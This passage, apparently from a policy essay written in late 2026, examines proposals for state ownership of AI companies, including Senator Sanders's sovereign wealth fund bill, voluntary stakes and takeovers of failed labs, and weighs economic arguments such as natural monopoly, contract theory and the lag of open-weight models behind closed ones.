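A government could also compete with AI companies instead of taxing or buying them. In *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) propose models run by public institutions under democratic control, which private companies would have to match or beat. Their example is Apertus, a Swiss language model that university researchers built on public supercomputers with properly licensed data. They rate it well above OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on transparency but accept that it doesn't seriously compete on performance.

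A public model could be useful without being the best. If it could process benefit claims adequately, a private supplier could not charge much more for the same work, and a government would have an alternative if a company threatened to withdraw its service. But a model far behind the frontier would do little to lower prices for the most demanding work, and keeping up would require very large spending on chips. Lower prices would also leave less profit to tax. In Jackson and Kanik's economic model, a monopolist displaces fewer workers than competing firms do, so competition from a successful public provider could speed up the job losses that other policies have to pay for.

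### Repeal and avoidance

All these measures depend on later governments keeping them. US corporate tax receipts fell by 15 per cent in fiscal 2025, partly because a new law let companies deduct more of their investment and partly because payment deadlines changed. A court can also cancel a tax after the government has spent the money, as the tariff refunds show. Drago and Laine's argument implies that repeal becomes more likely as automation advances, because bargaining power shifts from the people who rely on the payments to the companies that fund them.

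Companies can also avoid a tax that remains in force. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) notes that capital moves far more easily than labour, so taxing it often requires international cooperation. An AI company might register its models in a low-tax country and charge its American branch a large fee to use them, leaving little American profit to tax. AINews' *Anthropic Shares Policy Ideas to Prepare for AI-Driven Economic Shifts* describes a remedy that taxes a multinational as a single firm, according to where its customers are. If a company made a profit of $10 billion worldwide and 40 per cent of its sales were in the United States, America would tax $4 billion of that profit, wherever the models were registered. A country with few of the company's customers would gain little revenue.

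Public shareholding addresses tax avoidance, because a government that owns a tenth of a company has a claim on a tenth of its profits wherever the company books them. Korinek and Lockwood add that the value of the stake rises automatically if AI transforms the economy. Shareholding gives less protection against repeal, since a later government could sell the shares as easily as it could cut a tax.

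## Who is calling for nationalisation, and what they propose

In 2026, American politicians, executives and commentators used the word "nationalisation" for everything from a small gift of shares to the takeover of whole companies. These arrangements differ in how much profit and control the state gets.

| Arrangement | State's share of profits | State's control | American example |
|---|---|---|---|
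| Passive shares | In proportion to its holding | Little or none | The federal stake in Intel |
| Golden share | Little or none | Veto over certain decisions | US Steel |
| Voting stake | In proportion to its holding | Votes and board seats | Senator Bernie Sanders's bill |
| Wartime direction | None | Orders about what to make and for whom | Defense Production Act |
| Full ownership | All | Complete | A plan to turn failed AI companies into public agencies |

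Strictly, only full ownership or a controlling stake is nationalisation, but a government can have a great deal of power over a company without owning any of it. Reuters' *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended access to its most advanced models in June 2026 because of a government order to keep them from foreign nationals. Days later, OpenAI delayed the wide release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request.

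### The Sanders bill

The most detailed proposal is a bill before the U.S. Senate, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Sanders introduced on 18 June 2026. The bill would require any company with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI to give half of its shares to a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund that holds assets for the public.

Companies would pay this tax in new shares. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*, a critical analysis from a centre-right think tank, gives the example of a firm with 100 shares, which would have to create another 100 for the Treasury. An investor who owned 10 per cent of the firm would then own 5 per cent.

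The government would receive half of every class of share, including the shares with extra votes that many founders hold. Suppose a founder has 10 million shares with ten votes each, and other investors have 90 million with one vote each. The tax would cut the founder's votes from 53 to 26 per cent of the total and give the government exactly 50. The government could block any proposal that needed a majority, but it would need support from other shareholders to pass one. Because many small shareholders never vote, half the votes would usually be enough for control, so nationalisation is a fair description of the bill.

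Sanders calls the tax one-time, but the bill would require a company that later issued more shares, even to its own staff, to give the fund an equal number. Suppose a company worth $10 billion, half of it owned by the fund, raises $1 billion by selling new shares. The fund's holding rises from $5 billion to $5.5 billion, a gain equal to half the money raised, and the earlier private investors' holding falls from $5 billion to $4.5 billion.

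The bill covers four kinds of business:

- AI data centres
- the chips, computers and network equipment that go into them
- AI models trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> calculations
- advanced robots

It therefore applies to chip designers and robot makers as well as AI developers, but not to power stations or to companies that only use AI. An insurer that replaced all its staff with rented AI would keep all its shares, and the fund would gain only from what the insurer paid its AI supplier. A separate bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Build America Fund Act*, would set up a sovereign wealth fund for manufacturing.

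Companies that combine AI with other businesses would have to split within 90 days, and the tax would apply only to the AI part. Amazon, for example, would have to separate its AI data centres from its online shop. The new AI company could not share directors with the shop, lend it money or own any of it. Large companies usually take far longer than 90 days to split, and some would struggle to decide where to divide. For example, a search engine that uses a language model to answer most queries is both an AI service and an advertising business.

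Seven commissioners would manage the fund and vote its shares. The Senate majority leader would draw up the lists of candidates for four seats and the Speaker of the House for the other three. The president would nominate one person from each list, and the Senate would vote on the nominees. No more than four commissioners could belong to the same party, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct. Sanders's office describes the lists as bipartisan, but if one party controlled both chambers, its leaders would write all seven, though they would have to consult a senior member of the other party on five of them.

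The commissioners would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. They would also choose as many directors of each company as the fund's shares allowed. Those directors could pursue the same goals even if this reduced profit, and other shareholders could not sue them for it. Sanders said the commissioners could try to stop decisions that might cause widespread job losses, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*. The commission would have to publish its votes at least every three months and could not use them to coordinate competing companies.

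### Whether the fund could pay everyone $1,000

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a press release from Senator Bernie Sanders' office, estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion at current valuations and that a 5 per cent annual dividend could pay every American more than $1,000. The arithmetic is right, because 5 per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,020 for each of some 342 million people.

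The $7 trillion is harder to check, because the press release doesn't show how Sanders's office calculated it. A fund that owned half of each company would be worth that much only if the AI businesses the bill covers were worth $14 trillion in total. Their shares might fall once investors knew that directors could put other goals ahead of profit.

Finding the cash for annual spending would be harder still. The bill authorises Congress to spend 5 per cent of the fund's value each year, but no payment may require the fund to sell shares. Sanders told reporters that the money would come from company dividends. Private shareholders would own the other half of the shares and receive the same dividends, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year for the fund to receive $350 billion. By comparison, the federal government collected $452 billion in tax on all corporate profits in 2025.

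| Annual dividends as a share of company value | Fund's annual income | Income per American |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $350 billion | $1,020 |
| 1% | $70 billion | $205 |
| 0.5% | $35 billion | $102 |
| None | $0 | $0 |

Sanders accepts that many AI companies are not yet profitable. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that OpenAI's internal documents projected a $14 billion loss for 2026. An early payment of $1,000 is therefore very unlikely, though it could become affordable if AI took over most cognitive work and its owners earned enormous profits.

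Congress could also spend the money on health care, education or housing instead of sending it to households. Alaska's oil fund, which the bill cites as a model, paid each resident $3,284 in 2022 but $1,000 in 2025. Even if the AI fund paid out the full $350 billion, the payments would equal about 1.2 per cent of GDP. Restoring cognitive workers' income in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario would take about 9 per cent of GDP.

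The press release also claims that companies would bear the losses if their value fell. The government would lose no money of its own, because it would have paid nothing for the shares. But the fund would bear half of any fall in the companies' value, which would reduce the most that Congress could pay out.

### Voluntary stakes

On 5 June 2026, President Trump suggested a much looser arrangement, a "partnership" through which the public would benefit from AI companies' success. Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*, describes early talks about companies voluntarily giving shares to the government, which might then pay the returns to households as dividends. Officials also considered putting AI shares into "Trump Accounts", a savings scheme for children, according to eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom*.

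In an interview with TIME on 28 September, Trump said he would not nationalise the leading AI developers. When TIME asked why the government did not take shares in them, he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). Anthropic and the administration both denied having discussed a stake in the company.

In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI. American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds* cites reports that the company could donate shares to start the fund. In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5 per cent of its shares and had proposed that other American AI companies do the same. Reuters could not verify the report.

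If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, a 5 per cent stake would be worth $50 billion, or about $146 per American. Paying out 5 per cent of that each year would give each person about $7. If every company that the Sanders bill covers gave a 5 per cent stake, the payment would be about $100 a year, a tenth of what Sanders promises.

OpenAI may have other reasons for making the offer. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* suggests that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, might want public support, Trump's friendship or government contracts. Fear of losing half its shares under the Sanders bill would also give OpenAI a reason to offer a twentieth. But the bill cannot be the whole explanation, because Ma reports that Altman first raised the idea with Trump in early 2025.

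Even a small government stake could affect policy. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that 2 per cent of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, which would give the government a financial reason to help the company grow.

### What the federal government already owns

The US government has been buying stakes in private companies since 2025. *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026) reports that in August 2025 the government bought 9.9 per cent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion and became its largest shareholder. Much of the money came from grants the government had promised Intel but not yet paid. Trump told TIME that the stake had made the government about $60 billion.

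The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, counted about 20 companies with some form of federal stake in June 2026 and 40 by November. They include producers of chips, critical minerals and nuclear energy. The administration acquired some stakes by converting government loans into shares, and obtained a golden share in US Steel as a condition of approving the company's merger with Japan's Nippon Steel.

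Klaassen calls these purchases bids for control rather than rescues and criticises the government for having no plan to sell. The claim about control seems too strong for Intel, which announced in 2025 that the government's stake was passive and came without a board seat. Any control over Intel would have to come from the government's other powers, such as awarding contracts or withholding grants. The purchases show that an American president can acquire shares in dozens of companies without a general law on nationalisation, but they are much weaker evidence that he could take half of a company whose owners objected.

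### Taking over AI companies that fail

The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders want full public ownership, but only if the AI companies fail. Their August 2026 essay, *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, argues that the two companies may never be profitable. Training a leading model is very expensive, but the model loses its value within months when a better one appears. Competing models are similar, which keeps prices low, and Chinese and open-source developers give away models that are only a few months behind.

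Schneier and Sanders propose dividing each failed company in two. Congress would oversee the research and product teams, as it does the national laboratories. Local or regional public bodies would run the data centres like electricity or water utilities, charging users enough to pay for new equipment. Executives and investors would receive no generous payoff, and researchers would earn civil-service salaries. Schneier and Sanders accept that some staff would leave.

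The evidence that the companies might fail also weakens this plan, because it suggests that the public could manage without them. If free models are only a few months behind, a public agency could run those models and avoid the cost of two research laboratories. A commenter on Schneier's blog objected that someone would buy the pieces of a failed company anyway. Schneier and Sanders have a better case if the buyer would be another technology giant, because the sale would leave even fewer companies in control of the best models.

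*An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment* (Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) offers another critique, from the left. It urges Democrats not to bail out the AI industry if it collapses, because voters need to see public servants put them ahead of the rich. Schneier and Sanders could answer that their plan would save the laboratories without rescuing their owners. Senator Sanders's bill also forbids using the fund to bail out failing AI companies.

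The two proposals suit opposite futures. The senator's fund pays well only if AI companies become extremely profitable, as they might if AI did all cognitive work better than people. The takeover that Schneier and Nathan Sanders propose happens only if investors decide that the companies will not become profitable. A government could adopt both to prepare for either outcome, but after a takeover it would have laboratories to fund and no dividends to distribute.

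### The case against

Many opponents worry most about political power. David Sacks, who used to advise Trump on AI, warned that nationalisation would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" that is already under way. He fears that a government-controlled AI could "rewrite history, enforce ideological conformity" and carry out mass surveillance. Kyrylenko (2026), in *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes*, similarly argues that Trump's plans for stakes in AI would concentrate even more power in Washington. These objections are serious for full ownership or a large voting stake, but weaker for passive shares, which would not let officials decide how a model answers questions.

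In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer argues that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for political control or even state ownership, in the name of safety, jobs or shared wealth. This pattern is a good reason to be sceptical of such calls, but it is not conclusive for AI, because earlier technologies had no prospect of outperforming people at all cognitive work.

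A government that owned shares would also have a conflict of interest. Leddy, in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, quotes Cato's Tad DeHaven, who says of the government and AI companies, "It buys from them, taxes them, and investigates them." If a safety order reduced the value of a $1 trillion company by 10 per cent, a government with a 5 per cent stake would lose $5 billion, and one with a 50 per cent stake would lose $50 billion. Senator Sanders answers that board seats would let the public stop harmful decisions from the inside.

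DeHaven also rejects the comparison with the funds in Norway and Alaska, because those governments already owned or controlled the resources that paid for them. The Sanders bill calls AI a public resource too, on the grounds that companies built it from humanity's books, art, code and conversations. That is a reasonable argument for paying the people whose work trained the models, but it is less clear why the money should go to the Treasury instead. The argument also hardly applies to companies that make chips or robots.

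American Action Forum argues that the bill would weaken competition. American law generally bars one person from being a director of two competing companies, because that person could steer both towards higher prices. The fund would have directors at every large AI company, all with the same official goals. The bill bans coordination, but it would be hard to prove that directors who voted alike had coordinated. The Forum also expects suppliers to compete for the White House's favour rather than on the quality of their products.

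Alex Karp, the chief executive of the data-analysis company Palantir, opposes nationalisation but thinks its supporters are gaining ground. In June 2026 he said that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize". He had spent six months warning other technology executives. He blamed companies that boast about replacing their workers with AI, sometimes when they are really laying people off because they are losing to a stronger competitor. Karp wanted those executives to change how they talked about layoffs, so he had a reason to make nationalisation sound close. But Sacks also thinks that AI executives' predictions of mass job losses made voters more open to the Sanders bill.

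### Public opinion

Roll Call reports that sharing AI's profits with the public has supporters in the industry and on both sides of politics. According to Ma, even Sacks accepts that the Sanders bill appeals to some conservatives. Neither observation is polling evidence, and people who want a share of the profits may not want the government to vote on how the companies are run.

Polling does show hostility to the industry itself. In its September interview, TIME cited a finding that 71 per cent of Americans oppose building data centres. Some of these opponents may want public ownership of AI, while others may want less AI whoever owns it. A sovereign wealth fund would appeal more to the first group, because the fund's income would depend on the growth of an industry the second group wants to restrain.

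### Prospects in late 2026, and other countries

The Sanders bill has made little progress. BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists one sponsor and no action since the Senate referred it to the finance committee on the day Sanders introduced it. Roll Call judged it unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so Sanders would have to reintroduce it. If it passed, AI companies or their shareholders might challenge it as unconstitutional, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026).

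A voluntary stake is more likely in the short term, because Trump is open to one and OpenAI has reportedly offered one. But a gift of 5 per cent of one company would give the public very little money and perhaps no control.

Some other governments have invested in AI companies or built their own systems. China has backed AI firms through state venture capital funds for more than a decade, and these investments often give the government a say in the firms' decisions. One study found that 71 per cent of Chinese AI firms with both state and private venture funding received the state's money first. Britain launched a £500 million fund in 2026 to support domestic start-ups and reduce its dependence on foreign AI. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore run public AI laboratories.

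A country without a leading AI developer has nothing comparable to nationalise. Britain, for example, could take over the data centres on its territory, but not the American company whose models run in them. Its realistic choices are to build a public system, buy shares in foreign developers or tax what those developers sell to British customers.

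## The economic arguments for and against state ownership

A government can regulate a private company's prices, set safety standards for it and tax its profits without owning it. The economic case for state ownership therefore depends on ownership working better than these alternatives. Economists were arguing about this long before AI, mostly over industries like water, railways and prisons.

### Natural monopoly

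An industry is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two or more could. In symbols, however total output *Q* is split into *Q*<sub>1</sub> and *Q*<sub>2</sub>,

*C*(*Q*) < *C*(*Q*<sub>1</sub>) + *C*(*Q*<sub>2</sub>),

where *C* is the cost of producing a given amount.

Suppose an electricity network's wires cost £1 billion a year, and serving each of 10 million households costs another £20. One company can supply everyone for £1.2 billion, or £120 per household. Two companies that each ran wires past every house and won half the customers would spend £2.2 billion, or £220 per household. If they competed, each would be tempted to cut its price towards £20, and neither would recover the cost of its wires. Eventually one would close or be bought by the other, and the survivor could charge far more than £120.

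A public owner could charge £120, but so could a private company under a price cap, or the winner of an auction in which firms bid to charge households the least. Natural monopoly is therefore a reason to control prices, and a reason for state ownership only if regulation works badly, as it sometimes does. R Street Institute quotes the economist Alfred Kahn, who warned that a regulator responsible for an industry's performance comes to equate the public interest with that of the existing companies. Kahn later ran the board that regulated American airlines and concluded that it should be abolished. But a ministry that owns a company has even more reason than a regulator to protect it from competitors.

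### Whether AI developers are natural monopolies

Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) make the best-known case that they might be, in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*. They divide the industry into chips, cloud computing, models and applications. Training a model is very expensive, but answering one more question costs little. Good data can be expensive too. Google paid $2.1 billion for the fitness-tracker company Fitbit, partly to get health data. More users also provide more data for improving the model, which is the feedback loop described earlier. Narechania and Sitaraman expect only one or a few foundation models to survive for each broad use, such as writing text or generating images.

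They do not ask the state to take over developers. One of their proposals would stop cloud companies from competing with their own customers, much as a 1906 American law stopped railways from carrying goods in which they had a stake. They also favour equal-access rules and public alternatives to private services. Another law article, *Monopolization in Generative AI Market*, lists a nationalised supply of computing power, but only as a last resort.

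Goldstein and Salib (2026) reply in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that a fixed cost matters only in relation to the size of the market. Their rough figures are $1 billion to train a leading model, $5 billion to run it for users, and more than $10 billion in revenue. On those figures, two developers that split the market would spend $7 billion in total, 17 per cent more than one developer would. By comparison, two electricity networks would cost 83 per cent more than one.

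Goldstein and Salib's title overstates the case, because even a 17 per cent difference strictly meets the definition of a natural monopoly. They mainly argue that the waste is small and competition is worth paying for. But the $1 billion leaves out most research spending. If each developer also spent $10 billion on research, two developers would cost 69 per cent more than one. Not all of that extra cost would be waste, because two research teams discover different things.

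Goldstein and Salib's other main argument is that followers can catch up cheaply. OpenAI spent over $100 million on training GPT-4, the best model of 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a better one, V3, for just over $5 million. Critics objected that this figure excluded earlier research, but Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's did too. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model of given quality halves every eight months. At that rate, matching a $1 billion model would cost $125 million two years later.

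Followers also benefit because performance rises slowly with computing power. If doubling performance takes about 1,000 times as much computing power, a company with a tenth of the leader's computing power can reach about 80 per cent of its performance. That is enough for summarising emails, but a bank defending itself against hackers may pay a great deal for the remaining 20 per cent.

The two sides also disagree about how much user data matters. Goldstein and Salib argue that it now matters little, because developers improve their models mainly through reinforcement learning, with models practising on problems that have checkable answers. Engineers can write these problems without any users. Narechania and Sitaraman say reinforcement learning gives popular models an advantage, because they have in mind systems that learn from use. Both could be right about different kinds of work. A computer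 can check a proof, but the best test of legal advice or a sales pitch may be how clients respond. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories could pull ahead in at least one area, perhaps by training directly on users' feedback. If AI came to do all cognitive work, only customers could judge the quality of much of it.

### How far open-weight models trail

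If following is as cheap as Goldstein and Salib believe, open-weight models should stay close behind the best closed ones. For each open-weight model's score, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days since a publicly available closed model first reached it. The research group Epoch AI makes a similar comparison with its own index of general ability. Britain's AI Security Institute estimates the lag in cybersecurity in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, as does Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

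| Source | What it compares | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, best open-weight model (Kimi K3.1 Pro, China) | 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
| Raschka | General ability, best American open-weight model (Amazon Ergo) | 3 December 2026 | 6 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average lag | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
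| Barry | Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

These figures mostly support Goldstein and Salib. The lag has also stayed short for more than two years. At release, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds that the widest gap, 9.8 months, came with DeepSeek V3, so the example Goldstein and Salib rely on was unusually slow to catch up. Competition is also visible in prices. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that the model costs half as much as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and scores 55 on one widely used index, compared with 58 for Opus.

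Published tests may understate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, though. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of 4 to 6 months where the questions are public, but 8 to 10 months where they are private. Raschka adds that closed laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

A lag of a given number of months also matters more as progress speeds up. If the length of task that AI can do doubles every 3.6 months, as METR's November figures suggest, a model three months behind can handle tasks only about 56 per cent as long as the leader's, and a model six months behind only about 31 per cent. A leading developer could therefore lose its monopoly over each ability within half a year and still make large profits from the newest ones. Interconnects describes a similar market, in which open models make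 older tasks very cheap while closed models keep opening up more valuable ones.

Followers also need computers to serve their customers. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling the model in July 2026 because it had run short of computing capacity. Releasing the model's weights lets other companies run it, but they need data centres too. This fits Narechania and Sitaraman's argument that open models do little to reduce concentration in chips and cloud computing, where a few companies could favour their own models. Goldstein and Salib accept that those markets look more concentrated than the market for models. On the evidence of 2026, there is a weak case for nationalising the developers as natural monopolies and a better one for requiring the owners of data centres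 to serve everyone on equal terms.

### Quality that a contract cannot specify

Ownership can matter even without a monopoly. In their 1997 paper *The Proper Scope of Government*, Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny ask when a government should run a service itself rather than pay a private company to run it. Their main example is prisons. A contract can fix the number of guards, but it can't specify how patiently a guard should treat a frightened prisoner.

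In their model, a manager can put effort into two kinds of change. A cost cut saves an amount *c* but does harm *b* to quality, and an improvement adds a benefit *β*. A private owner can cut costs without asking anyone and keeps the whole saving. To be paid for an improvement, however, the owner has to negotiate a higher price with the government, and they split the benefit equally. The private owner therefore gains

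*c* + *β*/2.

A public manager needs approval for both kinds of change. The government could also replace the manager and still carry out much of the idea, which weakens the manager's bargaining position. The public manager gains only

(*λ*/2)(*c* − *b* + *β*),

where *λ* is the share of the benefit that the government would lose without that manager.

Suppose *λ* is 0.4, and hiring less experienced guards would save £1 million but do £1.5 million of harm. The private owner would make the cut, but the public manager would not. Suppose also that a new training scheme would be worth £1 million but take effort worth £300,000. The private owner would introduce it because he expects to get £500,000 for it, while the public manager would not because he expects only £200,000. If the scheme took effort worth £600,000, neither would introduce it, even though its benefits would still exceed the effort.

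Hart, Shleifer and Vishny argue that private owners cut costs too hard and public managers innovate too little. They conclude that governments should run services where cost-cutting does serious damage and new ideas matter less, such as policing and, with less certainty, prisons. They favour private companies for rubbish collection and weapons production.

Whether the economic arguments favour private or state ownership of AI depends on the work. They favour private developers for building new models, because improvements matter enormously and business customers can compare products and switch. But customers will not pay enough to protect people who never chose the product, such as households that lose power because an AI system mismanaged the grid. Those people need safety rules and a right to compensation, whoever owns the developer.

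Using AI to decide benefit claims or watch prisoners is much closer to the prison example, because unfairness is hard to define in a contract and a claimant can't take her claim to another benefits office. The government therefore has a good reason to run these systems itself, even if it rents the underlying model. Goldstein and Salib would likewise support a public laboratory with a specific goal that the market neglects, though they doubt that one could win a race for the best general model against companies rumoured to offer engineers $100 million.

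### Soft budgets and political interference

The Hungarian economist János Kornai used the term "soft budget constraint" to explain why socialist firms wasted so much. A firm has one when it expects the state to cover its losses, which gives it little reason to control costs.

Even a sensible minister may keep funding a project that should never have started. A state laboratory might have spent £100 million on a project that needs another £60 million and will be worth £80 million when finished. Finishing it would gain £20 million from that point, so the minister pays, even though the project as a whole loses £80 million. Managers who foresee this have little reason to turn down bad projects at the start. Private investors face the same temptation, but a company that keeps losing money eventually runs out of willing lenders.

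Private companies can have soft budgets too, as the bank rescues of 2008 showed. If hospitals and tax offices depended on one AI developer, the government would probably rescue it whoever owned the shares. The best protection is to make sure customers can move to another supplier, which is easier while open-weight models are only a few months behind the best closed ones.

Politicians may also use a company for purposes that have little to do with its business. According to R Street, the Trump administration used its special share in US Steel to stop the company closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. The institute also quotes complaints in OECD reports about "politically motivated ownership interference" in state-owned firms. Voters might approve of keeping the plant open, but they could see the cost of that support more easily if the government gave the town or its workers a grant instead.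 If AI could do most office work, a state-owned employer would face very strong pressure to keep staff it no longer needed.

Huddleston and DeHaven (2026), in *Government Ownership Isn’t the Answer to AI Anxiety*, also worry that a government office might buy from the AI company in which the state owns shares, even if a newcomer had a better product. They describe how the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to change its product. That example helps their case less, since officials put pressure on a company that the government did not own.

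### When ownership makes no difference

David Sappington and Joseph Stiglitz's 1987 paper *Privatization, Information and Incentives* sets out conditions under which a government could get everything it wants from a private producer.

Suppose the government values each correct benefit decision at £50. It auctions the right to do the work and promises to pay the winner £50 for each correct decision. If bidders expect to make a million decisions at a cost of £30 each, the right is worth £20 million, and competition pushes the bids up to that amount. The government pays out £50 million and receives £20 million, so it spends £30 million, which is what the work costs. After the auction, the winner keeps every pound it saves and loses £50 for every decision it gets wrong, so the result is at least as good as a perfectly run public office could achieve.

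This works only if several bidders are equally well informed about the costs, can afford to pay in advance and don't mind the risk. The government must also be able to measure what it values and keep its promise to pay. Processing routine claims might come close to meeting these conditions. Developing the next frontier model would meet almost none of them, because few companies could bid, nobody knows what it will cost, and officials can't easily measure safety or put a price on a discovery. A government would also find it hard to keep its promise if the winning bidder became enormously rich.

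Sappington and Stiglitz conclude that the main practical difference between public and private ownership is how easily a government can intervene later. It can give new orders to a public body, but it has to renegotiate with a private one or change the law. Easier intervention is an advantage if a system turns out to be dangerous in a way that no contract covered, but a drawback if a minister wants to save a plant before an election.

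### Dispersed knowledge and AI managers

In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that socialist planners could not run an economy rationally, because without markets for machines and materials they would have no prices to compare production methods. Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that planners could set trial prices and raise them wherever shortages appeared. Friedrich Hayek's 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society* raised a deeper difficulty. Much useful knowledge is local and short-lived, such as which machine is idle this afternoon or which customer is about to leave, and nobody can send it all to a central office. Prices avoid this problem because when a material such as tin becomes scarce, its price rises and manufacturers use less of it without needing to know why.

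Hayek's argument is against planning a whole economy, so it applies less to one state-owned laboratory among many private firms, which can still see what chips and engineers cost. It applies more strongly if the state takes over every laboratory, because then nobody outside the state can try a different idea. Goldstein and Salib argue that leading experts disagree so deeply about how to improve AI that only many large bets will show who is right. If ten companies each try an independent approach with a 20 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 89 per cent. If a single agency backs only two of the approaches, the chance is 36 per cent. The agency could fund all ten, but each year it would have to defend about eight failures to politicians.

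AI might weaken Hayek's objection. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig argue that AI can turn local know-how into data and greatly increase how much information a central office can process. An AI system that took part in every conversation at every branch of a bank would capture much of what the branch managers know. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect this to favour more centralised decisions and ownership. Their argument applies to giant private companies as much as to governments.

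I think this answers only part of Hayek's case. A central system can't collect knowledge that doesn't exist until somebody tries something. People also hide what they know when honesty would hurt them, as when a factory manager reports low capacity to get an easy target. And if every firm has AI, the economy planners are trying to follow will change faster.

AI managers could do more to reduce the problem of effort. In Hart, Shleifer and Vishny's model, the public manager neglects improvements because they bring too little reward. An AI manager that needed no reward would look for them anyway, if it did what its owner intended. Ownership would then matter mainly because it decides whose goals the manager pursues. But AI could also strengthen the case for private companies. If a system could review every conversation between guards and prisoners, a government could write and enforce a much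 more detailed contract, making it harder for a private prison to save money by treating prisoners badly.

Better managers would do little about soft budgets, because the minister decides whether to rescue a project. An AI system might predict the £80 million loss before work began, but the minister could still ignore the prediction.

### A stake or a profits tax

Much of the appeal of public ownership is that it shares the money. In a June 2026 survey reported by Schena (2026) in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, about seven in ten Americans thought AI companies should have to transfer half their stock to a sovereign wealth fund. A tax could raise the same money, and under some conditions taxation and public ownership are identical.

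If the state takes half of a company's shares as non-voting shares, it receives half of everything the company pays to shareholders. A 50 per cent tax has the same result if the company can deduct its investment immediately, the state refunds half of any loss, and investors expect the tax to last as long as the stake. In both cases, the private owners of a company that was worth £10 billion are left with £5 billion.

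The effect on future investment depends on the details. The table shows an investment of £100 that pays back £120 a year later.

| Arrangement | Private owners put in | Private owners get back | Their return |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stake or tax | £100 | £120 | 20% |
| 50% state stake, company invests its own profits | £50 | £60 | 20% |
| 50% tax, investment deducted at once | £50 | £60 | 20% |
| 50% tax, investment deducted a year later | £100 | £110 | 10% |
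| 50% state stake, fund gets a free share for every new one sold | £100 | £60 | −40% |

In the second and third rows, the state in effect pays half the cost and takes half the proceeds, so any investment that was worth making before is still worth making. Delaying the deduction halves the return. Investors who need at least 10 per cent would then only just accept this project and would reject anything less profitable.

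The last row resembles the rule in Senator Sanders's bill that companies issuing new shares must give the fund an equal number. Private investors supply all the new money but get half the proceeds, so the £100 would have to turn into £220 for them to earn 10 per cent. A company could avoid the rule by borrowing or by investing its own profits, but many AI developers have no profits to invest. A loss-making developer would have a similar problem with a profits tax unless the state actually sent it refunds.

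A one-off stake can also discourage investment if investors expect another. If they see a 20 per cent chance that the state will later take half of a successful project, they expect to lose a tenth of what it pays back. To earn 10 per cent on average, they need £122 back from each £100 instead of £110. A government that has taken half once will find it hard to convince investors that it won't do so again, and a surprise tax creates the same problem.

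A tax reaches more companies than a stake does, which matters a great deal if AI developers have little market power. Goldstein and Salib imagine a world in 2045 with a GDP of $672 trillion, in which four AI companies each earn $10 trillion in annual revenue. Competition holds their profit margins to 1 per cent, so each makes $100 billion in profit. A fund that owned half of all four would receive $200 billion a year, or 0.03 per cent of world GDP, even though AI accounted for about 6 per cent of the world's economic activity. Most of the gains would go to the companies' customers or to a supplier with more market power, such as a chipmaker. A tax on all profits or on consumption would reach those gains. A stake in AI developers would therefore be worth having mainly if Narechania and Sitaraman are right about monopoly.

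### Buying shares at the wrong time

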